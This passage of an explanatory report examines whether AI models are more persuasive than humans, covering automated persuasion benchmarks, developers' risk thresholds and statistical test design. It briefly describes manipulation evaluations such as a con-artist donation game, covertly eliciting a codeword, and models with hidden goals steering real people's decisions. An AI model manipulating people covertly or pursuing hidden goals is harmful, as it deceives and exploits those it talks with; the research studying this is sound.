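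Such a penalty does not necessarily make a model less persuasive once a conversation starts. In the first experiment on college fees, the chatbot told some people that it was an AI and others that it was a human teacher, and Chen and colleagues found no significant difference in its effect. The disclosure could still reduce total influence if it made fewer people willing to start a conversation. A model with twice a human's effect per conversation would have only the same total effect as the human if half as many people agreed to talk with it.

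Participants in the American and British study read about a contact and imagined how they would react. They received no actual message, so the study did not measure whether they would reply. People who dislike the idea of political chatbots may still reply to one that asks about something they care about, just as people who say they hate campaign advertisements still watch them.

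## Automated tests and developers' risk thresholds

The evidence so far comes from studies with human participants, which are slow. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took months, while a developer may want an answer before releasing its next model. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) points out that human studies are also expensive, which limits how many topics and models they can cover. And some kinds of persuasion, such as convincing people to hand over their savings, would be unethical to test on real participants.

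Automated tests replace the person being persuaded, the rater or both with software. A model may try to persuade another model that plays a person, or a judge model may decide which of two texts is more persuasive. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of this kind on 15 models, for a total of about 37,000 persuasion attempts. That is more than twice the number of conversations in the three studies of attitudes by Hackenburg and colleagues.

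Some automated studies count attempts to persuade rather than successes. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found at least one persuasive technique in 99.96% of models' replies in simulated everyday conversations, compared with 63.4% of human replies on Reddit. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind, so these figures don't mean that the models are 1.6 times as persuasive.

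### PersuasionArena

Singh and colleagues built their test, PersuasionArena, from companies' posts on Twitter. They found about 1.57 million pairs of tweets in which the same company had said nearly the same thing within 45 days but one version had received many more likes. In the main task, a model tries to improve the less popular tweet. A judge model then decides which of two competing versions would do better, and each competitor receives an Elo score based on many contests. The two original tweets also compete, and the more popular one represents the best human persuader.

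The paper gives two incompatible results for GPT-4o. According to the abstract, GPT-4o loses 36% of contests with the best human persuader, but the introduction gives the human a 64% chance of winning. The introduction is probably right, because a model that Singh and colleagues trained scored higher than GPT-4o, and even the best model beat the more popular human tweets on only a few tasks.

Neither figure could show that a model is twice as persuasive, because win rates and Elo scores don't measure how much more persuasive it is. A like is also weak evidence that a tweet changed anyone's view. The "best human persuader" is whichever of two tweets did better, so it partly reflects luck and doesn't represent a person who reliably writes popular tweets.

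The test also depends on how well the judge predicts what people will like. Without special training, the best model picked the more popular tweet 57.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Training on the tweets raised this to 78.8%. Singh and colleagues trained the judge on all the tweets, including those set aside for testing, so its accuracy on them may overstate how well it judges a version that no audience has seen.

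People may not be much better at this kind of prediction. Singh and colleagues examined more than 1,000 advertisements on which expert marketers at a large company had spent over $10 million. The marketers' budget for an advertisement did not correlate significantly with how well it performed.

### Models persuading models

*Persuade Me if You Can*, a framework by Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), measures a change of view rather than a preference between texts. One model argues for a claim and another rates its own agreement from 1 to 5 before, during and after the conversation. The score is the change in agreement divided by the largest change possible in that direction:

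if agreement rises: (after − before) / (5 − before)

if agreement falls: (after − before) / (before − 1)

A persuadee that moves from 2 to 4 gives the persuader a score of 2/3, or 0.67. One that moves from 4 to 5 gives a score of 1, although it moved only half as far, because it could move no further. Like the persuasion rate, this score depends on how much of the remaining opposition the persuader wins over.

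Zero on this scale means no change, so its scores can be compared as ratios, unlike Elo scores. Bozdag and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B outperformed Claude 3 Haiku by 30%, a ratio of 1.3. But this ratio describes how well models persuade other models. The framework has no human persuaders, so it can't show that a model is twice as persuasive as a person.

The result also depends on which model is being persuaded. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation than Llama 3.3 70B, so the same arguments would score lower against it. Sometimes a strong persuadee argued a weaker persuader out of its assigned false claim, then reported agreeing with its partner. The persuadee's reported agreement fell sharply when the final question restated the original claim.

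Bozdag and colleagues checked whether the persuadee models' ratings matched what the models wrote. Human annotators read 125 conversations and classified the persuadee's stance as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral, which matched the model's rating 76% of the time. This is evidence that a model's ratings are fairly consistent with what it writes, but not that the same conversation would have persuaded a person.

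The researchers point out that their framework ranked three Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's experiment with human readers. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match one time in six.

### Whether simulated persuadees react like people

A more demanding check uses arguments whose effect on a real person is known. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from r/changemyview. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta for changing the poster's mind. The researchers told eight models to play the poster and judge whether each reply had changed their mind.

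The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the people, so averaging several simulated persuadees would probably not fix these errors.

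The models also differed in how often they were persuaded. By design, half the replies had persuaded the real person. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was persuaded by about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 by about 33%. Replacing GLM-4.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the simulated persuadee would therefore make the same replies look 2.4 times as persuasive.

This test may be harsher than necessary. Someone may not have awarded a delta because they never read the reply, and no judge could detect that from the text. A test of persuasiveness also only needs to measure the average effect, and errors about individuals can cancel out unless they favour one side. People in the study responded more to replies that introduced new material, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post and gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals. If human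 and AI persuaders differ in these ways, a simulated audience could misjudge the gap between them even with thousands of conversations.

Judge models do better when they only have to pick the text that looks more convincing. In one of Dementaviciute and colleagues' tests, the judge model agreed with human verdicts on pairs of written arguments 77% of the time. But these verdicts, like debate judges' scores, don't show whether anyone's view changed.

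Simulations can underestimate persuasion as well as overestimate it. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), models with a hidden goal steered 65.4% of decisions by real people but only 34.7% of those by simulated people, although the simulations covered 14 scenarios and the human study covered only four.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* represents the persuadee's beliefs explicitly instead of asking a model to play a person. Its simulator breaks each message into separate claims, updates a network of linked probabilities, and writes a reply that reflects the new beliefs. Researchers can therefore see which claim caused a change, but the simulator still needs checking against people before anyone relies on the size of the changes it predicts.

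### Nine tests of the same models

If automated tests all measured the same ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues tested this on 15 models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They used the same simulated persuadee and the same judge in every test that needed them. The tasks included persuading a simulated person to eat less meat, rewriting a text to make it more persuasive, and convincing another model of a false claim.

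They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Among the eight tests that gave reliable results, the average correlation was only 0.25. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Repeating a test mostly gave similar results, so random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

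Most of the agreement came from the weaker models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the ten models the researchers ran on their own computers, the average correlation was 0.35. Among the five most capable ones, it was 0.00, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.19. A developer comparing how persuasive its newest model is with its competitors' models could get almost any result, depending on the test.

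One reason is that models refuse some tasks. Two of the tests come from OpenAI. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist seeking a donation from another model that has $100. In MakeMeSay, it tries to get another model to say a secret codeword without realizing it. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every one of MakeMePay. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as a failed attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion but among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation.

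Refusals can also be hard to spot. When told to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of supporting it. When it did argue as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its low overall score therefore reflected its frequent corrections rather than an inability to mislead.

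Excluding outright refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, so refusals explain only part of the disagreement. One test measured how far a model could shift another model's opinion on social and political claims. Its scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the models' results on standard tests of knowledge and following instructions, so a developer could mistake a general improvement for a specific improvement in persuasion.

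Some of these tests can still produce meaningful multiples. A model that gets an average of $40 from its target in MakeMePay is twice as successful as one that gets $20. But this only compares two models against one simulated target. To compare the model with people, researchers would need to have human con artists play the same game and find out whether real targets behave like the simulated one.

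### OpenAI's persuasion levels

Developers use such tests partly to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas, including persuasion. Roughly, Medium meant that a model's content was about as persuasive as human-written content, and High meant that it was more persuasive. Critical meant that the model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI said it would not release a model that still rated High after safety measures.

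The High level was defined by comparison with humans but set no multiple, so a model 1% more persuasive than people would qualify, as would one twice as persuasive. It also didn't specify how skilled the human persuaders should be or whether the model could write more than they did. The models in the 2026 experiments had about 1.9 times the effect of professional canvassers, which would probably count as High. When restricted to human speed and message length, they only tied with coached debaters, which seems closer to Medium.

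OpenAI sometimes measured the effect ratio directly. According to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), audio clips made by the model had 78% of the effect of human clips on people's opinions, and spoken conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with people. OpenAI rated the voice mode's persuasion risk as Low. After comparing the model's text with articles by professional writers, it rated the text's risk as just within Medium.

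For later models, OpenAI relied partly on a test based on r/changemyview, the forum that the University of Zurich researchers also used. The model wrote replies to posts from the forum, and human raters scored them and existing human replies for persuasiveness without knowing which were which. OpenAI reported the result as a percentile, defined as the probability that a random model reply would score higher than a random human one. The *o3-mini System Card* (2025) placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI treated anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

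This figure is a win rate, although OpenAI called it a percentile, and the same win rate can correspond to very different multiples of human persuasiveness. Suppose raters correctly identify the more persuasive reply, and the effects of human and AI replies each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points, the figure from the earlier study of single messages. A model at the 85th percentile would then have an average effect about 5 points larger than the humans' average.

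| Average human effect | Average model effect | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pp | 7 pp | 3.5 |
| 5 pp | 10 pp | 2.0 |
| 10 pp | 15 pp | 1.5 |

The real test measured even less than this, because the raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed and may not have held the view it argued against.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories in April 2025. It said it would address the risk through measures including its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracked only capabilities that met several criteria, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A large but gradual shift in public opinion may not meet that criterion.

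### A forecast about a developer's label

The change shows the danger of using a company's own rating to measure progress. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2025), a question on a forecasting website, asked whether OpenAI would report a persuasion rating of High or above by the end of 2025. Only the rating from before safety measures were applied counted. The ten forecasters gave this a 41% chance when the question closed on 17 February 2025.

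That figure combines a forecast about models with a forecast about OpenAI. For example, someone might have thought there was an 80% chance that a model would become more persuasive than people and a 50% chance that OpenAI would then rate it as High and say so, which gives 40% overall. Someone else could reach 40% by being unsure about the models but certain that OpenAI would report whatever it found.

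Two months after forecasting closed, OpenAI stopped using the persuasion rating. After that, OpenAI would have had no High rating to report even if a model had doubled the effect of the best human persuaders. A "no" at the end of the year would therefore be very little evidence that models had not become more persuasive. The 41% is also weak evidence of expert opinion because it comes from only ten forecasters.

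### Google DeepMind's threshold and outside rules

As OpenAI dropped its threshold, Google DeepMind introduced one in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. It covers models that could be misused to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, if the change is also likely to cause severe harm on a large scale.

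This threshold depends on the consequences of a model's influence, not on whether the model is more persuasive than people. A model could be twice as persuasive as a human without reaching it, if its influence were limited to harmless subjects. It could also reach the threshold while being less persuasive than a human in each conversation, because it can talk with far more people. The nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues are a natural test for it because they measured changes in both beliefs and behaviour. However, they compared a Google model with information cards, so they can't give the ratio of the model's effect to that of human persuaders.

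| Threshold | Outcome | Human comparator | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High level, 2023–2025 | Persuasiveness of content | Content written by people | Any lead over people |
| OpenAI's Critical level, 2023–2025 | Acting against one's own interests | None | None |
| OpenAI's mark for superhuman performance on r/changemyview | Raters' scores | Replies by forum users | None; a win rate above 95% |
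| Google DeepMind's threshold, 2025 | Changes in beliefs and behaviour, and resulting harm | None | None; the change must be "substantial" |

None of these thresholds measures whether a model is twice as persuasive as a human, nor were they designed to. A multiple of human persuasiveness might also be a poor safety threshold. A model that doubles a tiny effect may be harmless, and one that is only slightly more persuasive than human fraudsters could do great damage if it can contact millions of people.

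Anthropic did not set a threshold for persuasion in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be a risk but considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

Dementaviciute and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* lists manipulation and influence operations among the malicious uses of AI in both its 2025 and 2026 editions. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation.

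Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend that regulators ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. The scoring of refusals matters because a model that refuses to manipulate people in a test may still be very good at it if someone removes its safeguards. Developers can measure that ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training, which outside researchers usually can't do.

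## How to build a test of the claim

None of the developers' thresholds specifies which quantity would have to double, so a test has to start by defining it. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers should define the quantity they want to measure, called the estimand, in precise terms that don't depend on any statistical model. Drury and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* that an estimand in a drug trial has five components: the population, the treatments, the endpoint (the outcome to measure), the summary measure, and intercurrent events. Intercurrent events happen after treatment starts and affect what the outcome means. Examples in guidance from the FDA, the American medicines regulator, include stopping the assigned treatment and using an additional one. In a persuasion experiment, the equivalents would be leaving the conversation early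 and looking up the answer elsewhere.

Here is a complete example for a model and professional canvassers.

| Component | Choice |
|---|---|
| Model | One dated version of Claude Opus 4.6 with one fixed instruction |
| Human comparator | Canvassers with at least a year's experience at any British fundraising firm, who see the topics a week ahead and compete for prizes |
| Control | A chat of similar length with the same model about travel |
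| Audience | British adults who accept a paid invitation to a text conversation |
| Topics | Policy questions on which the House of Commons voted in 2026, with the side to argue chosen at random |
| Limits | Ten turns or 20 minutes, any message length, pasting of prepared text allowed |
| Outcome | Average agreement on three 0–100 scales, one month later |
| Intercurrent events | People who leave early, look things up or meet a refusal from the model still count in their assigned group |
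| Summary measure | The model's persuasive effect divided by the canvassers' |

The claim to test is then that, for this audience and averaged over these topics, the model changes agreement a month later by more than twice as much as the canvassers do. Changing any row changes the question. Removing the limit on message length, for example, makes the model's speed part of its measured persuasiveness. The choice of outcome matters just as much, because a model that doubles the human effect on one measure may not double it on another. Hölbling and colleagues found that the seven studies they combined measured persuasion in many ways, including changes of attitude, intentions to act, compliance, and ratings of how effective a message seemed.

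### Better is not twice as good

Let A, H and C be the average outcomes with the model, the human persuaders and the control group. The model is more persuasive than the humans if A − H is above zero. It is more than twice as persuasive if

A − C > 2 × (H − C)

which rearranges to

A − 2H + C > 0

A − 2H + C equals (A − H) − (H − C), so a model passes the test only if its lead over the humans is larger than the humans' own effect. A model can be clearly more persuasive than humans and still fail. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' lead of 4.1 pp over coached debaters was highly significant, but the debaters' own effect was 9.7 pp, so A − 2H + C was −5.6 pp.

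Medical researchers use the same kind of test to compare a new drug with an older one and a placebo. *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses* (Mielke and Munk, 2009) tests whether the new drug's effect exceeds Δ times the older drug's. Researchers usually set Δ below 1, to show that a new drug keeps most of the older one's benefit, but the same mathematics works for Δ = 2. In one trial the paper describes, 50.0% of patients with depression achieved remission on duloxetine, 36.9% on paroxetine and 29.5% on a placebo, so duloxetine's effect was 2.8 times paroxetine's. But each group had fewer than 90 patients, which made the estimate of A − 2H + C imprecise. It was 5.7 pp with a standard error of 12.8 pp, which is hardly any evidence that the true multiple is above two.

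The inequality can also hold when the model is worse than the humans. If canvassers lowered agreement by 5 points and the model lowered it by 6, A − 2H + C would be −6 + 10 = 4. Researchers should therefore first check that the humans had a positive effect. Mielke and Munk note that a preliminary test of this kind does not usually require a larger sample.

A control group also helps when neither the model nor the human seems persuasive. According to *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, a trial without a placebo group cannot show from its own data that it could have detected the difference between an effective treatment and an ineffective one. Similarly, if a model and a human get the same average rating in a study without a control group, they may be equally persuasive, or the participants may not have been reading.

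### How many conversations the test needs

The three averages come from separate groups, so their variances add. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n outcomes has a variance of σ²/n. Multiplying H by two doubles its error and quadruples its variance:

variance of A − 2H + C = σ² × (1/nA + 4/nH + 1/nC)

Adding one person to a group reduces its term by about 1/nA², 4/nH² or 1/nC². For a fixed total of N people, the variance is smallest when these reductions are equal, which makes the ratio nA:nH:nC equal to 1:2:1. The variance is then 16σ²/N, compared with 18σ²/N for three equal groups. If a human conversation costs four times as much as either of the others, however, equal groups give the most precision for the money.

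The donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues had 1,528 people in the Claude group, 1,019 in the canvasser group and 341 in the control group. For testing whether Claude is twice as persuasive as canvassers, these 2,888 people provide about as much precision as 2,130 would if half were in the canvasser group and a quarter in each of the other two.

Suppose σ is 20 pp, the model's true effect is 20 pp and the human's is 8 pp. A − 2H + C is then 20 − 16 = 4 pp. For an 80% chance of detecting this in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the standard error must be 4/(1.645 + 0.842), or 1.61 pp. Setting 16 × 20²/N equal to 1.61² gives an N of about 2,500. Of these people, 1,250 would talk with humans and 625 would be in each of the other two groups. Showing only that the model is more persuasive than the human would take about 70 conversations, because the difference is 12 pp and the comparison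 needs only two groups.

The number depends heavily on how far the true multiple is above two. The human effect is 8 pp in every row below.

| True model effect | True multiple | A − 2H + C | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pp | 3 | 8 pp | 620 |
| 20 pp | 2.5 | 4 pp | 2,500 |
| 18 pp | 2.25 | 2 pp | 9,900 |
| 17 pp | 2.125 | 1 pp | 39,600 |

If the model is exactly twice as persuasive as a human, no sample is large enough to show that it is more than twice as persuasive. To show that it is about twice as persuasive, a researcher could choose a range for the ratio in advance, such as 1.8 to 2.2, and require the whole confidence interval to fall inside it.

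If first ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with final ones, adjusting for them would cut the unexplained spread from 20 pp to 12 pp and the number of conversations needed from 2,500 to about 900. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, which tested the approach in six political science experiments with 13,163 American adults, recommends it for most such studies. The same adjustment isn't possible for donations, because nobody has given anything before the conversation. Donations also vary more. The published intervals for the donation experiment imply a spread of about 40 pp even after adjusting for people's stated willingness to give, which would quadruple the sample needed to detect the same A − 2H + C.

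Hackenburg and colleagues set their sample size without a power calculation. They aimed for about 1,000 completed conversations with each human group and recruited as many people as their schedule, their budget and Prolific's participant pool allowed.

### A confidence interval for the multiple

Fieller's method gives a range for the multiple itself. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, it tests every possible ratio and keeps the ones that the data do not reject. Let a and h be the persuasive effects of the model and the humans, sa and sh their standard errors, and sah their covariance, which measures how much their errors move together. A multiple r is in the 95% interval if

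(a − r × h)² ≤ 1.96² × (sa² − 2r × sah + r² × sh²)

The covariance matters because both effects are calculated by subtracting the same control average. If the control group happens to give unusually little, both effects will look too large. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which uses Fieller's method in live tests of a language model, can leave out the covariance because it divides the average of one group by the average of a separate group.

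In the donation experiment, Claude's effect was 21.3 pp (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), the canvassers' was 6.6 pp (1.5 to 11.6), and the difference was 14.7 pp (11.3 to 18.1). Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 2.40, 2.58 and 1.73. The variance of the difference equals sa² + sh² − 2sah, so the covariance is (2.40² + 2.58² − 1.73²)/2, or about 4.7. Putting these figures into Fieller's inequality gives

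18.1r² − 245r + 432 ≤ 0

which holds for multiples from about 2.1 to 11.5. This interval is a calculation from the published figures rather than a result from the paper, and rounding in those figures could move its upper end by almost a point either way. The estimated multiple of 3.2 is therefore very uncertain, but the data do reject a multiple of two. The direct test agrees, since A − 2H + C is 14.7 − 6.6 = 8.1 pp, with a standard error of 3.7 pp. If Claude had exactly twice the canvassers' effect, a result at least this high would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time.

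The delta method, a common approximation, would give a much narrower interval of 1.2 to 5.2, which includes two. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that it works well when the denominator is precise but fails when the denominator may be close to zero. In the donation experiment, the standard error of the canvassers' effect was 39% of the effect itself.

If the human effect is not significantly different from zero, Fieller's interval has no upper limit. This happened in the ten-month follow-up of the policy experiments. The models' effect was 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3), the humans' was 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9), and the difference was 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4). Fieller's interval excludes only multiples between about −0.5 and 1.4, so the data are compatible with a multiple of 2, but also with 2,000 or with negative multiples below about −0.5.

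An unlimited interval correctly shows that the data provide little information about the ratio. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. The standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, has this problem. Franz adds that reporting ratios only when their intervals are finite also makes the stated confidence unreliable, so before seeing the interval, researchers should commit to reporting it whether or not it is finite.

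### Sampling topics

These calculations measure uncertainty only about the topics in the experiment. The ten policy statements in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are not a random sample of political questions, because the elite debaters picked the ones they expected to argue best. If the debaters chose well, the multiple for other topics may be higher. But they may have preferred topics with plenty of evidence to cite, which could have helped the models more than it helped them.

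Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024), in *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, recommend sampling topics as well as people because results may vary with the topic. Researchers would draw topics at random from a long list and run the same experiment on each. It helps if someone else wrote the list. *DeliberationBench* (2026) took its 12 topics and their policy proposals from earlier Deliberative Polls, events at which members of the public discuss policies in depth, and randomly assigned one topic to each participant. Its control group talked with a chatbot about travel. This mattered because half the topics concerned how people interact with AI chatbots, and just using one might have changed participants' views.

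Suppose that A − 2H + C varies between topics with a standard deviation of 3 pp. Using T topics then adds 3²/T to the variance of its estimate, however many people take part. The earlier example allowed a total variance of 1.61², or about 2.6. With 50 topics, the test needs about 2,700 conversations instead of 2,500, and with ten it needs about 3,800. With three topics, the added variance is 3, which already exceeds 2.6, so no number of conversations is enough.

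Researchers can include this uncertainty by treating topics as random effects. The statistical model then treats the topics as a sample from a larger set and estimates how much they vary. Clifford and Rainey, in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs*, describe two ways to analyse such experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues used random effects for persuaders and persuadees but fixed effects for the ten issues. Their main analysis gives each issue its own average rating but estimates one effect for each type of persuader across all the issues. To generalise to other issues, researchers must also let the effects of the AI model and the humans vary by issue.

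Brain-imaging researchers have a similar problem when they show many people the same few pictures. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that analysing variation between people and variation between pictures separately still produces too many false positives. The correct analysis includes both at once as crossed random effects. In a persuasion experiment, the analysis should include topics, persuaders and persuadees together, because each persuader argues several topics with many people.

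### Sampling persuaders and finding the best one

Human persuaders are also a sample, and because the test doubles H, it doubles the error from choosing unusually strong or weak ones. If persuaders' individual effects have a standard deviation of 2 pp, using K persuaders adds 4 × 2²/K to the variance of A − 2H + C. In the earlier example, the test would need about 3,600 conversations if it used 20 persuaders and about 2,600 if it used 100. Recruiting more persuaders is therefore often better than asking the same ones to hold more conversations. A claim about one model doesn't have to allow for the choice of model, but a claim about AI models in general does, because the test includes only a few of those available.

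Testing a model against the best human requires two stages. Under the earlier assumptions, a debater's average over 18 conversations has a standard error of about 3.5 pp. If all 56 elite debaters had the same true effect of 8.3 pp, the luckiest would typically appear to have one of about 16 pp, well above the models' average of about 13 pp.

Researchers should therefore use one set of conversations to choose the best persuader and a new set, with different persuadees, to measure that person's effect. With 400 new conversations, the standard error would be 0.75 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues did this for a group of laypeople, whom they selected in a tournament and then tested on new persuadees in the main experiment. Even a perfect second stage would find only the best persuader among those who entered, not the best persuader alive.

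The same precaution applies to the model. If researchers try six models with ten instructions each and report the best combination, its result will also be partly luck. They should choose the combination using earlier data and keep it the same throughout the test. The model and the human persuaders should have similar opportunities to learn from such data, unless the claim is about a prepared model against unprepared people. Researchers also need to record the model's exact version and settings, because a company can change a model without changing its name. If the company updates the model during the experiment, researchers should analyse the new version separately.

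### Blinding, missing answers and advance plans

Hiding from persuadees whether their partner is a human or a model is appropriate for comparing what the two write. But if a campaign would have to tell people they were talking with an AI, the experiment should tell them too, because the label might change the effect. Even without a label, many people will guess. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask persuadees to guess because most returned for more conversations, which the question might have affected. An experiment with one conversation per person can ask after the final rating. Analysts can also work with coded group names until they have decided which answers to exclude.

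Missing answers can bias a test of doubling more than a test of whether the model is better. Suppose 5% of the people assigned to a human persuader give no final rating, and they would have scored 20 points lower than the rest. H is then 1 pp too high, and A − 2H + C is 2 pp too low, half of the 4 pp in the worked example. If the missing people would have scored 20 points higher, A − 2H + C would be 2 pp too high, which favours the model.

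Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results using Lee bounds, which remove the highest or lowest results from the group with fewer missing answers until both groups have lost the same share. This gives a best and a worst case. A claim of doubling would require A − 2H + C, not just the models' lead, to be positive in both cases.

Preregistration should cover the whole estimand, the threshold of two, the sample size, the rules for excluding people and how to treat model refusals. It should also name one main measure. Otherwise, researchers could calculate the effect ratio, the odds ratio and the effect per minute, and report whichever comes closest to two. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the difference between Claude's and the canvassers' donations, which is good evidence that they did not choose this comparison after seeing the results. A study of doubling should likewise preregister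 A − 2H + C.

### Decision rules

In the table, "clearly" means that a one-sided test at the 5% level, chosen in advance, supports the condition. To disprove the claim, the data must clearly support the opposite. Failing to meet a condition is not enough.

| Meaning of "twice" | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Twice the persuasive effect | A − 2H + C and H − C are both clearly above zero |
| Twice the persuasion rate | The same, after dividing each effect by the additional share of people who received the message |
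| Twice the level of support | A − 2H is clearly above zero |
| Twice the odds of support | The odds ratio of model to human is clearly above 2 |
| Wins twice as often | The model clearly wins more than two-thirds of comparisons, leaving out ties |
| Needs half as many exchanges | After subtracting the control group's results, clearly more people reach the target after k exchanges with the model than after 2k with a human, for a k chosen in advance |
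| Twice the lasting effect | The first rule, using outcomes measured after the chosen delay |
| Twice the effect for the same money | The model's cost per person persuaded is clearly less than half the human's |
| Twice the effect of the best human tested | The first rule, with the human chosen using earlier conversations |
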